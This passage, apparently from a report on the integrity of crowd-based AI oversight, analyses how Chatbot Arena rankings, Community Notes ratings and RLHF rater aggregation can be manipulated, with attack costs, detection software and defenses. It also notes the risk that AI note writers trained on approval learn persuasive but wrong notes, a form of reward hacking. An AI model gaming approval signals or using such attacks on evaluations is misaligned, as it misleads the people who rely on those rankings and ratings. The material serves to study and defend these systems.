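Models with fewer votes are easier to move up or down the ranking. The leader in this simulation had 14,514 votes, while the model in fifth place had 47,703. Arena also shows new models more often, so an attacker needs fewer interactions to encounter them. New models are therefore the most vulnerable, and journalists and bettors watch them most closely. Developers can also promote their own models more easily, because they can keep records of what those models write.

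### What the attack would cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here *N* is the number of actions the attacker takes, and *m* is the maximum number the site allows per account. The three costs are the price of an account, the price of each action, and the one-time cost of building software to recognize the target.

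On a site with no protection, an attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing, so the main expense is the software that recognizes which model wrote an answer. Collecting answers from 30 models to build it costs about $2.20 per prompt, or at most $440 for 200 prompts. This estimate has never applied to Arena itself, which has always had some protection, including bot detection.

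Defenses work by raising the other two terms. Moving the fifth-placed model to first takes 206,000 interactions, so each of these defenses would add roughly the following cost. The $2.20 comes from the study, and the other prices and the limit of 100 are illustrative:

| Defense | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Login, with accounts at $1 and 100 actions per account | $2,060 |
| A test for bots on every action, at 0.2 cents each | $412 |
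| A new prompt for every action, at $2.20 each | $453,200 |

Requiring voters to log in adds little protection if accounts are cheap, though it would add more if every account needed a real person. Hiring 2,060 people at $24 each, the typical value of the free product that Amazon reviewers accept, would cost about $49,000. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that a rich attacker who hired many people could avoid detection. Requiring login may also change who votes and what they ask, because some people behave differently when they aren't anonymous.

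Limits on how fast an account can vote are most useful against someone in a hurry, such as a bettor with a deadline. They need not affect many honest users, since the average user in the data cast only 3.5 votes.

Requiring new prompts looks by far the strongest defense, but the estimate that it would add $453,200 to the cost of an attack assumes that the attacker has to train new software for each prompt. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) built software that recognized models from their answers to prompts it had never seen. In tests on real answers from Arena, it identified between 22 and 30 answers out of 30 for each model and set of unseen prompts. If one such program works for most prompts, the added cost could be far lower than estimated.

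New prompts would help even less in rankings of image generators. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) identified with about 87% accuracy which of 19 models had made a picture, without choosing the prompts. Their accuracy was about 99% when they checked only whether a picture came from one target model.

The cost formula also leaves out punishment. The threat of punishment may deter large developers better than any of the technical defenses do, though not anonymous bettors.

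### A deliberately blurred ranking

Arena can also look for people whose votes don't fit the usual pattern. In the simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target wasn't in the pair. It failed against attackers who used the public ranking to pick the higher-placed model in those pairs, which most people would also pick.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore suggest adding random noise to the published scores while keeping the true ones secret. An attacker who copies the published order will sometimes favor models that honest voters don't, and these mistakes accumulate. In the simulations, more noise made attackers easier to catch.

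More noise also makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else. When two models are almost level at the top, even a little noise could put the wrong one first and mislead customers and developers, just as a successful attack would. Keeping the true scores secret would also be hard while Arena releases past votes for research, because anyone with enough of the votes can estimate them.

Breckenridge and colleagues proposed adding noise to the totals of secret ballots while still announcing the true winner. The Arena can't add noise to its ranking and still report the true result, because the result is the order of the models.

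### Votes on other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes nearly all of their interactions. Min and colleagues simulated an attacker who votes on every pair, choosing whichever result helps the target most. This works because the software fits all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the target's rank.

They report that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank, though bigger gains took thousands. A model in 92nd place gained five places with 5,000 votes and ten with 20,000. An attacker who waited for the target model to appear gained at most one place with 5,000 votes and five with 20,000. These figures count every pair of models shown as a vote, so they correspond to the interactions in the earlier simulation.

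Arena couldn't stop this attack by keeping the target out of the attacker's pairs, because the target still gained five or six places. When 100,000 honest votes arrived during the attack, the target's gain shrank by only about one place on average.

The attacker has to recognize every model, which is harder than recognizing one. With 25 models to choose from, the software identified the right one about 79% of the time. In a simulation that included such mistakes, the attack still beat the simpler strategy, although the gains were smaller.

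Min and colleagues also tried some defenses. Suspending users who kept giving the same response removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack, but more varied voting remained a problem. They then discarded every vote for a model whose past scores gave it less than a 30% chance of winning. The target model still gained six or seven places, instead of about ten. This filter also discards honest votes whenever a weaker model gives the better answer, which makes it harder for an underrated model to rise.

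### Added models and chosen prompts

Fleisig and colleagues showed that an attacker can also change which models take part or what people ask them. They used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models:

| Attack | Limit in the test | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Prompts that suit the target | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
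| Copies and chosen prompts together | 10 copies and 10,000 prompts | 45 places |

These are the best results, and most models gained less. Adding copies raised models by 2.7 places on average, and combining copies with chosen prompts moved only nine models up by more than ten places. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, since a few extra points could move them past the whole cluster.

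Voters can raise a model's rank by choosing prompts it handles well, without lying or recognizing the model. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added copies of real votes on prompts in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Proof of personhood wouldn't stop this attack, because a thousand real people who asked honest questions in Hungarian would have the same effect. Watching for unusual languages wouldn't be enough either, because prompts chosen for traits such as creativity or mathematical content produced gains of up to 14 places.

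Copies work because the Bradley–Terry model in effect ranks competitors by Borda count, a voting rule with well-known weaknesses. Under a Borda count, each voter ranks all the options, and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose 40 voters prefer A to B and 60 prefer B to A. Then someone adds C, which every voter ranks just below A. The 40 now rank them A, C, B, and the 60 rank them B, A, C:

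| | Points before C joins | Points after C joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 140 |
| B | 60 | 120 |
| C | – | 40 |

On Arena, adding a model that usually loses to model A but often beats model B can move A above B, even though nobody has changed their mind about the two. Ten identical copies of such a model would be easy to notice, but developers regularly release families of similar models. In the Arena data, including or leaving out one family moved some other models by up to four places relative to each other. Chance can explain only some of that movement.

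### Defenses and larger rankings

A simple protection against copies is to limit how many similar models anyone can submit. Fleisig and colleagues also tested scoring based on a version of the Borda count that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. In the example above, B would still beat A by 73.3 points to 70 after C joined, and A would need three copies of C to get ahead.

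They adapted this rule to Arena by giving more weight to wins by models that usually do well. With a partial version, the largest gain from copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.7 places to 2.8. Using the new weights in full raised the average gain to 4.4 places. The partial version limits the most extreme manipulation but doesn't make the ranking stable.

To counter chosen prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that extra Hungarian questions wouldn't give Hungarian more weight. But if every language counted equally, 20 votes in a rarely used one would matter as much as tens of thousands in English, and an attacker could buy those 20 votes cheaply. To prevent this, the ranking would need a minimum number of votes per group, or smaller weights for small groups.

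Recommended defenses against dishonest votes include verified logins, checks for people whose votes always help the same model, and limits on how many pairs a user can view without voting. The limits would make it harder to wait for a target model to appear.

The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already in the ranking. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as the test data, so an attack that took 10,000 votes in the test might take 500,000 there. Arena's rankings for code and search are closer in size to the test data, which makes them easier targets.

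The researchers simulated all of these vote-rigging attacks, because attacking the live site would have corrupted a ranking that other people use. Arena's team said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. As of 2026, there still appears to be no public confirmation of vote rigging on the live site. This is only weak reassurance, since Arena holds the voting logs and has a commercial interest in people trusting its results.

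### Choosing among private versions

A developer can also gain an advantage with the site's permission. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million Arena votes and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. The Decoder reports that Google tested 10 and Amazon 7.

Testing many versions helps a developer partly through luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each private score by about 10 points. The highest-scoring one will then seem about 20 points better than it is. That advantage disappears if Arena scores the released model only on new votes. But if voters do like some versions more than others, the developer can still pick the one they like most, even if it is no better at anything else.

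Companies with many models in the ranking also receive more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI got about 19% and 20% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared about 30%. In one experiment, when the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This result doesn't show how far the model would have climbed in the live ranking.

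Arena, then called LMArena, rejected the charge of favoritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer can submit as many private versions as it has capacity to test, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. It added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. On X, it argued that if private tests help developers match what millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing".

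Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. Arena replied that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI. But Singh and colleagues had submitted private versions as part of their research, so the study itself may account for some of the nine.

The two sides agree that private testing happened and that Arena published scores only for released models, but they disagree about whether this was fair. Even with equal access to private testing, a company that can afford to train 27 versions would have an advantage over one that can afford two, because it has more to choose from. Equal access also wouldn't settle whether matching voters' preferences is good, because a model can learn to please raters without becoming more accurate or safer.

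Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private tests at a time. Publishing every score would let readers see how many versions a company tested to get a high one. An AI oversight panel would need the same rule if developers could submit several versions of a model and release only the one that passed.

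### When two votes decide first place

Even without an attacker or private tests, the order of the top models can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues searched several rankings for the most influential votes, removed them and recalculated the scores. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two, or about 0.003%, changed which model came first.

The two models at the top were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. According to The Decoder, one of these models had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th in the two removed votes, and another AI model judged both votes unusual. They could have been misclicks. The finding uses old data, so it doesn't mean two votes would change the current leader. The researchers also chose the votes with hindsight, and removing two at random would almost never matter. But when the leaders are that close, an attacker could probably change the order by adding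 a few votes.

In most of the other rankings, changing the leader took a larger share of the votes, though still a small one. It took 28 of 29,845 votes in Arena's ranking for images and 61 of 24,469 in its ranking for search. MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was the exception, at 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the experts and the better questions probably explain the difference. An AI panel could use both, but it would then hear from fewer people.

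Arena could also declare a tie when the evidence doesn't show which of two models is better. Buying a few votes would then rarely turn a loser into a sole winner. This would not have protected the September 2025 bet, because its rules broke ties by the alphabetical order of company names.

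## Faked agreement in Community Notes

On Arena, extra votes raise a model's score even if they all come from one company's fans. X designed Community Notes, its fact-checking program, to give little weight to such one-sided support. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Ohlhaver and colleagues recommended this approach, called bridging, after studying Idena.

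Meta, TikTok and YouTube have built similar programs. Since September 2025, AI systems have also written notes on X. Volunteers decide whether the public sees these notes, whereas Arena's voters only influence how people see a model.

### How the score works

X's software predicts each rating on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), using this formula:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

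- *μ* is the overall average, the same for every rating.
- *i_u* is the rater's generosity, or how readily they call notes helpful.
- *i_n* is the note's quality.
- *f_u* and *f_n* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when the two lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways.

Users don't tell X their politics, but the software fits its values as closely as possible to all the ratings, and the resulting viewpoint scale roughly matches left and right. Goyal, Arora and Goel explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) that a note's quality is then approximately the average of its ratings after subtracting the other terms. X shows a note if its quality is above 0.40.

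Suppose the overall average and each rater's generosity are both 0.17, and every rater has a viewpoint of either +0.5 or −0.5. Two notes get these ratings:

| | Raters at +0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | Rated helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 200 helpful | 20 not helpful | 91% |
| Note B | 18 helpful, 2 not helpful | 18 helpful, 2 not helpful | 90% |

For Note A, the average rating is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so

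$$1 = 0.34 + i_n + 0.5f_n \qquad 0 = 0.34 + i_n - 0.5f_n$$

Adding the two equations gives a quality of 0.16, and the note fails. Another 200 supporters at +0.5 wouldn't help, because the average on that side would still be 1. Note B has less than a fifth as many raters, but it passes because both sides average 0.9, which gives a viewpoint of zero and a quality of 0.56.

The example leaves out penalties that pull the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. These penalties also matter when only one side rates a note. If nobody at −0.5 had rated Note A, many combinations of quality and viewpoint would fit its 200 unanimous ratings. The algorithm's published settings penalize a large quality score five times as heavily as a large viewpoint score, so the algorithm would attribute most of the support to viewpoint. Note A's quality score would be about 0.29, still too low.

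Bridging also hides many notes. By January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes, and X was showing 7.9% of them. Another 88.1% still needed more ratings. Some of those had hardly any raters, while others had plenty of support but only from one side, which can happen to a true note on a divisive subject. An AI panel that used bridging would have the same problem with a real danger that only one side took seriously. A stalemate would keep a model off the market if the panel needed broad agreement to approve it, but would leave the model in use if the panel needed broad agreement to withdraw it.

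### Accounts that only appear to disagree

Bridging depends on knowing who usually disagrees, and X's software infers this entirely from past ratings. One party with several accounts can give them rating histories that suggest opposing views. When the accounts later agree on a note, their support looks like agreement between opposing sides. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, measured how much damage this could do. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. The team ran every experiment on a copy of X's public data, not on the live site.

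In one simulation, 100 fake accounts ended up spread across viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then took notes less than two weeks old and estimated how many extra ratings would push each one above 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten:

| Note's quality before the attack | Fake viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Fake viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
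| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (not shown) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that fake accounts could take up any viewpoint found among real raters. Within the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. A small group could often get a note shown if it was already close to the threshold, but not if the crowd had firmly rejected it. The same kind of attack could also push a note that X was showing back below the threshold.

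Selvam and colleagues put the cost of the attack at $30.50 per note. That pays for ten accounts, each with a $3 monthly phone plan, and ten ratings at 5 cents of labor each. The estimate leaves out the labor of building rating histories. Each account in the simulation had rated 100 other notes, which at 5 cents each would add $50 for ten accounts. Even then, the attack would cost about $80. Proof of personhood would make the accounts harder to get, but ten hired people could fake disagreement just as well.

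The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. For each note, the software in effect plots the ratings against the raters' viewpoints and draws a straight line through them. The score depends on the line's height at the middle of the viewpoint scale. Suppose everyone who rated a note is near −0.5 on that scale and called it helpful. If someone at −1 then calls it unhelpful, the line tilts and becomes higher at the middle. The software treats that rating as evidence that people on the other side would like the note, although none of them has rated it.

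Inferring viewpoints from ratings also works poorly for new accounts. Goyal and colleagues point out that the software treats a rater as neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate their viewpoint. A newcomer therefore looks impartial even though their views are unknown. An AI panel that met only once would have this problem with every member. Its organizers could ask members about their views instead, but an attacker's members could lie.

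### Ratings that X asks for

Attackers choose which notes to rate, so X now checks each note's score against ratings from contributors it chose to ask. X requests these ratings by sending a notification or listing the note in a feed of notes that need help. Other ratings come from contributors who happen to see the note. The software recalculates the score using only the requested ratings, and X doesn't show the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings.

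Selvam and colleagues explain the benefit with an example in which X asks a random 1% of contributors to rate a note. An attacker with ten accounts would usually have none in the sample. To expect ten in the sample, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts, whose phone plans would cost $3,000 a month instead of $30. Kleros draws its jurors at random for the same reason. X has the further advantage that contributors outside the sample can still rate the note, so the check doesn't reduce the total number of ratings.

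The hundredfold increase comes from a cost model, not from attacks on the live site. The model assumes that fake accounts and honest contributors are equally likely to respond when asked. If an attacker controls 1% of all accounts and those accounts always respond, while only one in ten honest contributors does, the attacker would supply about 9% of the requested ratings. An AI oversight panel could reduce this problem by paying members to respond or by replacing those who don't.

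X has several other safeguards, and the simulation left out all of them because it tested only the core formula:

| Safeguard | What X does | Likely effect on faked agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated raters | Looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspicious ways, and can drop their ratings | Strongest against accounts that attack many notes |
| Very active raters | Recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters | Helps once the same accounts have rated a great deal |
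| Support from both sides | Requires at least four helpful ratings from each side | Adds little, because the fake accounts already appear on both sides |
| Waiting period | Collects more ratings on notes that have provisionally passed | Gives honest raters time to respond |
| Prediction of reversals | Estimates whether a note's status will change | Not measured |
| Reasons given by raters | Uses labels such as "incorrect information" to identify bad notes | Not measured |

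The $30.50 is therefore the price of beating the formula once, and beating X's whole system probably costs more. A bad note that got through would attract more raters once it was public, and might then stop being shown. But the researchers didn't look for the most efficient attack, so the formula alone may be weaker than they found.

### Hiding one side's notes

An attacker may also want to keep accurate notes off its own side's posts. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated this with invented notes and raters. They gave each note a true quality, which is unknown for real notes, and checked the results of X's open-source algorithm against it. Most of their simulations used 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread unevenly as they are on X.

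In a small test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and only 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. Real contributors rate only a tiny fraction of notes. Under those conditions, the ordinary biases of honest raters caused the algorithm to hide more than 40% of helpful notes, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in generosity. When the notes were highly polarized, nearly 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

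These error rates overstate how bad the results were, because a note counted as unhelpful even if it only just missed the threshold. In simulations without polarization or hostile raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones the algorithm should have published.

The researchers then added hostile raters, who gave bad ratings to helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this every time, without coordinating, the algorithm hid every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones. X has a filter that discards people whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. The filter caught hostile raters while they were rare. Above 12%, they changed the verdicts to match their ratings, so the filter no longer caught them.

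Coordinated raters did more selective damage by rating honestly except on helpful notes that leaned one way. The algorithm began hiding more of the targeted notes once the coordinated group made up about 5% of raters. At about 20%, it hid all the helpful ones, while notes leaning the other way were almost unaffected. The share of targeted notes it published fell from about 20% to 1%. In a polarized population where people chose notes by viewpoint, as few as 5% of raters could hide 90% of the helpful notes on one side.

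Those shares would require many accounts on X. Goyal and colleagues counted about 412,000 people who each rated more than ten notes in six months of 2024. Five percent of that would be about 20,600 accounts, which would cost about $62,000 a month in phone plans, and 20% would cost about $250,000 a month. A state or a wealthy company could afford either sum, though hiding that many accounts would be harder. A group that cared about only a few notes would need far fewer accounts.

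The simulated attackers also had an unrealistic advantage, because they always knew which notes deserved to pass. Real partisans would sometimes attack notes that would have failed anyway. Observers might also notice if X suddenly stopped showing notes that corrected one side. But they would have to work out which side each note favored, and the algorithm's estimates of viewpoint became less accurate during these attacks.

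People have tried to organize this kind of voting on the real site. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers. After X showed a note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, the channel asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About 24 hours later, the note had lost its helpful status. The timing suggests the appeal worked, although other contributors could have changed the result on their own. The magazine found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

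Goyal and colleagues propose giving less weight to people whose ratings reveal little about a note's quality once the software has allowed for their viewpoint. They tested this on 45 million real ratings, to which they added simulated groups that gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. Their method reduced the distortion of the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the groups. It also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on popular notes. But the method measures quality by other raters' opinions, so a person who kept noticing errors that everyone else missed would lose influence, much as UMA voters lose tokens for picking the losing side.

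### Letting AI write the notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that both people and AI systems should write notes, but only people should rate them. They argued that the public trusts the notes because of who judges them, so it matters less who writes them. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X.

They also suggested training AI writers on the ratings. One model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the AI writer would be rewarded for a high predicted quality score. The researchers warned that if approval and accuracy don't match perfectly, an AI writer trained to win approval could learn to produce persuasive notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They also worried that AI would produce more notes than volunteers could rate, that the notes would all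 become equally bland, and that human writers would lose interest.

X opened the program to AI writers in September 2025. According to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, anyone can run one, but its drafts must first pass automated checks. For instance, at least 95% of its latest 50 notes must have working links. After that, the number of notes it can submit depends on its success rate:

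$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{notes rated helpful} - \text{notes rated not helpful}}{\text{all notes counted}}$$

A writer with a rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. This limit protects volunteers from a flood of poor notes, and it means an AI writer can submit more notes only by winning approval.

AI writers took over much of the note-writing within a year. They submitted 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May. In June, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful.

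So far the volunteers have coped. X's writer used 22% of their ratings in June, partly because it deletes notes that are doing badly. It checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a small hostile group could get an accurate note deleted before most people had seen it. People have also kept writing notes, and R Street Institute found that they wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 a month throughout its study, which ended in March 2026.

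### Approved or accurate

Between September 2025 and March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones, but these rates aren't fairly comparable because AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes that its own AI writer published over three months with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

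The AI notes did worse partly because they usually came later and had less time to collect ratings. Individual raters preferred them. AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher among raters in the political center, and they also had an advantage on the left and a smaller one on the right. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. X labels AI notes as AI-written, so raters weren't choosing them by mistake.

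When raters called an AI-written note unhelpful, about half the time they said the post hadn't needed a note. Some of these notes corrected jokes as if they were factual claims. The R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary. This is evidence that the crowd can reject AI work that is accurate but pointless.

It is less clear that the crowd can reject work that is convincing but wrong. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to check 634 health notes that volunteers had rated helpful. Only 73% passed tests of relevance, correctness and helpfulness. The researchers concluded that volunteers often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. However, the AI models may have made mistakes, and people wrote all of these notes before X allowed AI writers. *Truth with a Twist* (2026) found that notes using more persuasion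 techniques, such as oversimplifying causes, got slightly higher ratings on average, although some techniques, including appeals to patriotism, lowered ratings.

There is also evidence that approved notes are usually right. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the COVID-19 notes it examined entirely accurate. In tests by Wu and colleagues, notes from larger AI models scored higher than human ones. The quality of today's AI notes is therefore less of a concern than the risk that training writers to win approval could gradually make approval a less reliable sign of accuracy.

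X already trains its AI writer this way. One of its two writing models learned from data on what people had found helpful, and another model discards drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. X separately checks whether sources support what a note says about images and videos. But Miller and colleagues judge the writer by its approval rate, its speed, how many people see its notes and how many ratings it uses. None of these measures would show whether the writer was becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate. X could find out by having experts check a random sample of the notes it shows, without telling them which ones AI had written.

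Letting raters correct a note may work better than only letting them accept or reject it. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which its AI model Grok drafts and then revises in response to suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions published by early May. The notes generally improved with revision, most of all when someone had challenged the main claim. Grok was more likely to adopt factual corrections than opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Yet X showed these notes less often than ordinary ones, mainly because too few people took part.

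The company that runs Community Notes controls the scoring formula, decides whose ratings to request, and now writes most of the notes it shows. Its AI writer has to follow the same rules as everyone else's. The company has published the code for the writer and the scoring, so outsiders can rerun the scoring, which they can't do with Arena's full voting logs.

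## People whose ratings and opinions train AI models

Community Notes raters decide which notes the public sees. Developers also use people's judgments to shape how an AI model behaves, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Software uses many such choices to build a reward model, which can score any answer. The developer then trains the AI model to write answers that score highly.

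Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual assumption about raters. If two answers deserve scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, a rater prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, on a different scale from Arena's. If one answer deserves a score one point higher than the other, it should win 73% of the time.

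The reward model also scores answers that no rater saw, so a few people's choices can affect millions of conversations. The raters are therefore an oversight body, even if each sees only a series of small paid tasks. The software combines their choices much as a voting rule would. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the usual training methods can amount to a Borda count.

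### A constitution from the public

Anthropic also trains models with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. An AI grader, instead of a human rater, picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle. Anthropic's staff wrote the list, but *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public wrote one.

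A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They voted on proposed rules for a chatbot, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 rules, of which 275 remained after moderation.

Software called Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

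$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

This is a form of bridging. A statement that 95% of one group and 70% of the other support scores 0.67, while one with 86% support in both scores 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so no statement could pass with less than 72.3% support in either group. The researchers set this cutoff by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.

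They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

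Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the company considered recruiting through social media ads, newspaper articles and its own contacts before choosing an invited sample. It also screened out people who hadn't recently discussed or read about generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and submitted nonsense. Screening and moderation work well against confused people, but a coordinated group could pass both.

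A few coordinated votes could have kept a popular statement out. The 38,252 votes were spread over 275 statements, an average of at most 139 each. If a statement had 70 votes from each group and 90% support in both, its score would have been 0.81, and nine extra votes against it within one group would have pulled it below the cutoff. Getting an unpopular statement accepted would have been much harder, because it needed broad support in both groups. The main protection was that an outsider couldn't easily get nine people into the sample.

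The organizers had far more influence than any nine participants. The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner, moderated the statements alone and removed about three quarters of them. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. They published the data and explained these choices, so outsiders can at least check them.

### OpenAI's survey on its rules

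For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples rather than write principles. Roughly a third were in the US, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their rankings.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had the model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the document, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside.

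The internal review gives OpenAI a veto, much like the ones that stopped several attacks on DAOs. Reviewers could have used it to reject a harmful rule if an organized group had joined the sample and pushed for one, but also to reject a rule that the public wanted and the company didn't. OpenAI also acknowledges that it didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether the people who prompted a change would have approved of it.

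### How one rater can mislead the software

Raters who care how a model behaves may have a reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. They proved that two recent methods for combining the preferences of raters who disagree are not strategyproof. With one of them, which adds up the raters' estimated preferences, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case eliminate nearly all the benefit to the group.

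This example adds labels and numbers to an abstract one in their proof. Suppose a developer has to choose between two styles of answer. Ten raters each give accuracy a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. An eleventh wants the model to favor a political party and gives that a weight of 1. None of the eleven cares whether the model uses British spelling.

| | Accuracy | Favors the party | British spelling | Total if all are honest | Total after the lie |
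|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| Style B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 9.95 |

The eleventh rater hides the political preference and pretends to give British spelling a weight of 10, the maximum the method allows. Style B now wins, so the rater gains 0.1 and the other ten lose everything they wanted. Nobody objects to the false preference, because the others have no opinion on spelling.

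A rater can exaggerate a preference by always choosing the same way. Someone with a mild preference for British spelling would choose it about 73% of the time when two answers were otherwise equal, so a rater who chooses it every time appears to have a very strong preference.

The example is deliberately extreme, because there are only two styles and the ten honest raters have weak preferences while the liar claims the strongest one possible. It also depends on the software estimating each rater's preferences separately before adding them up. If a developer pools all the comparisons instead, a rater who supplies 1% of them can't have unlimited influence.

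### What a median costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any fully strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve only 1/*k* of the benefit that the best model would have given the group. They build on a classic theorem that when a vote can have three or more outcomes, the only rule that never rewards lying is to let one fixed voter decide. If 1,001 raters each have a different favorite but share nearly the same second choice, following one rater satisfies only that person, although the second choice would have satisfied almost everyone.

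They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. For each feature of an answer, it takes the median of the raters' weights instead of the sum. In the spelling example, ten raters give spelling a weight of 0 and one claims 10, so the median is 0 and the lie has no effect. The median for accuracy is 1, so style A wins. Because the software estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons, the method also chooses the model that would do best if those estimates were wrong in the least favorable way.

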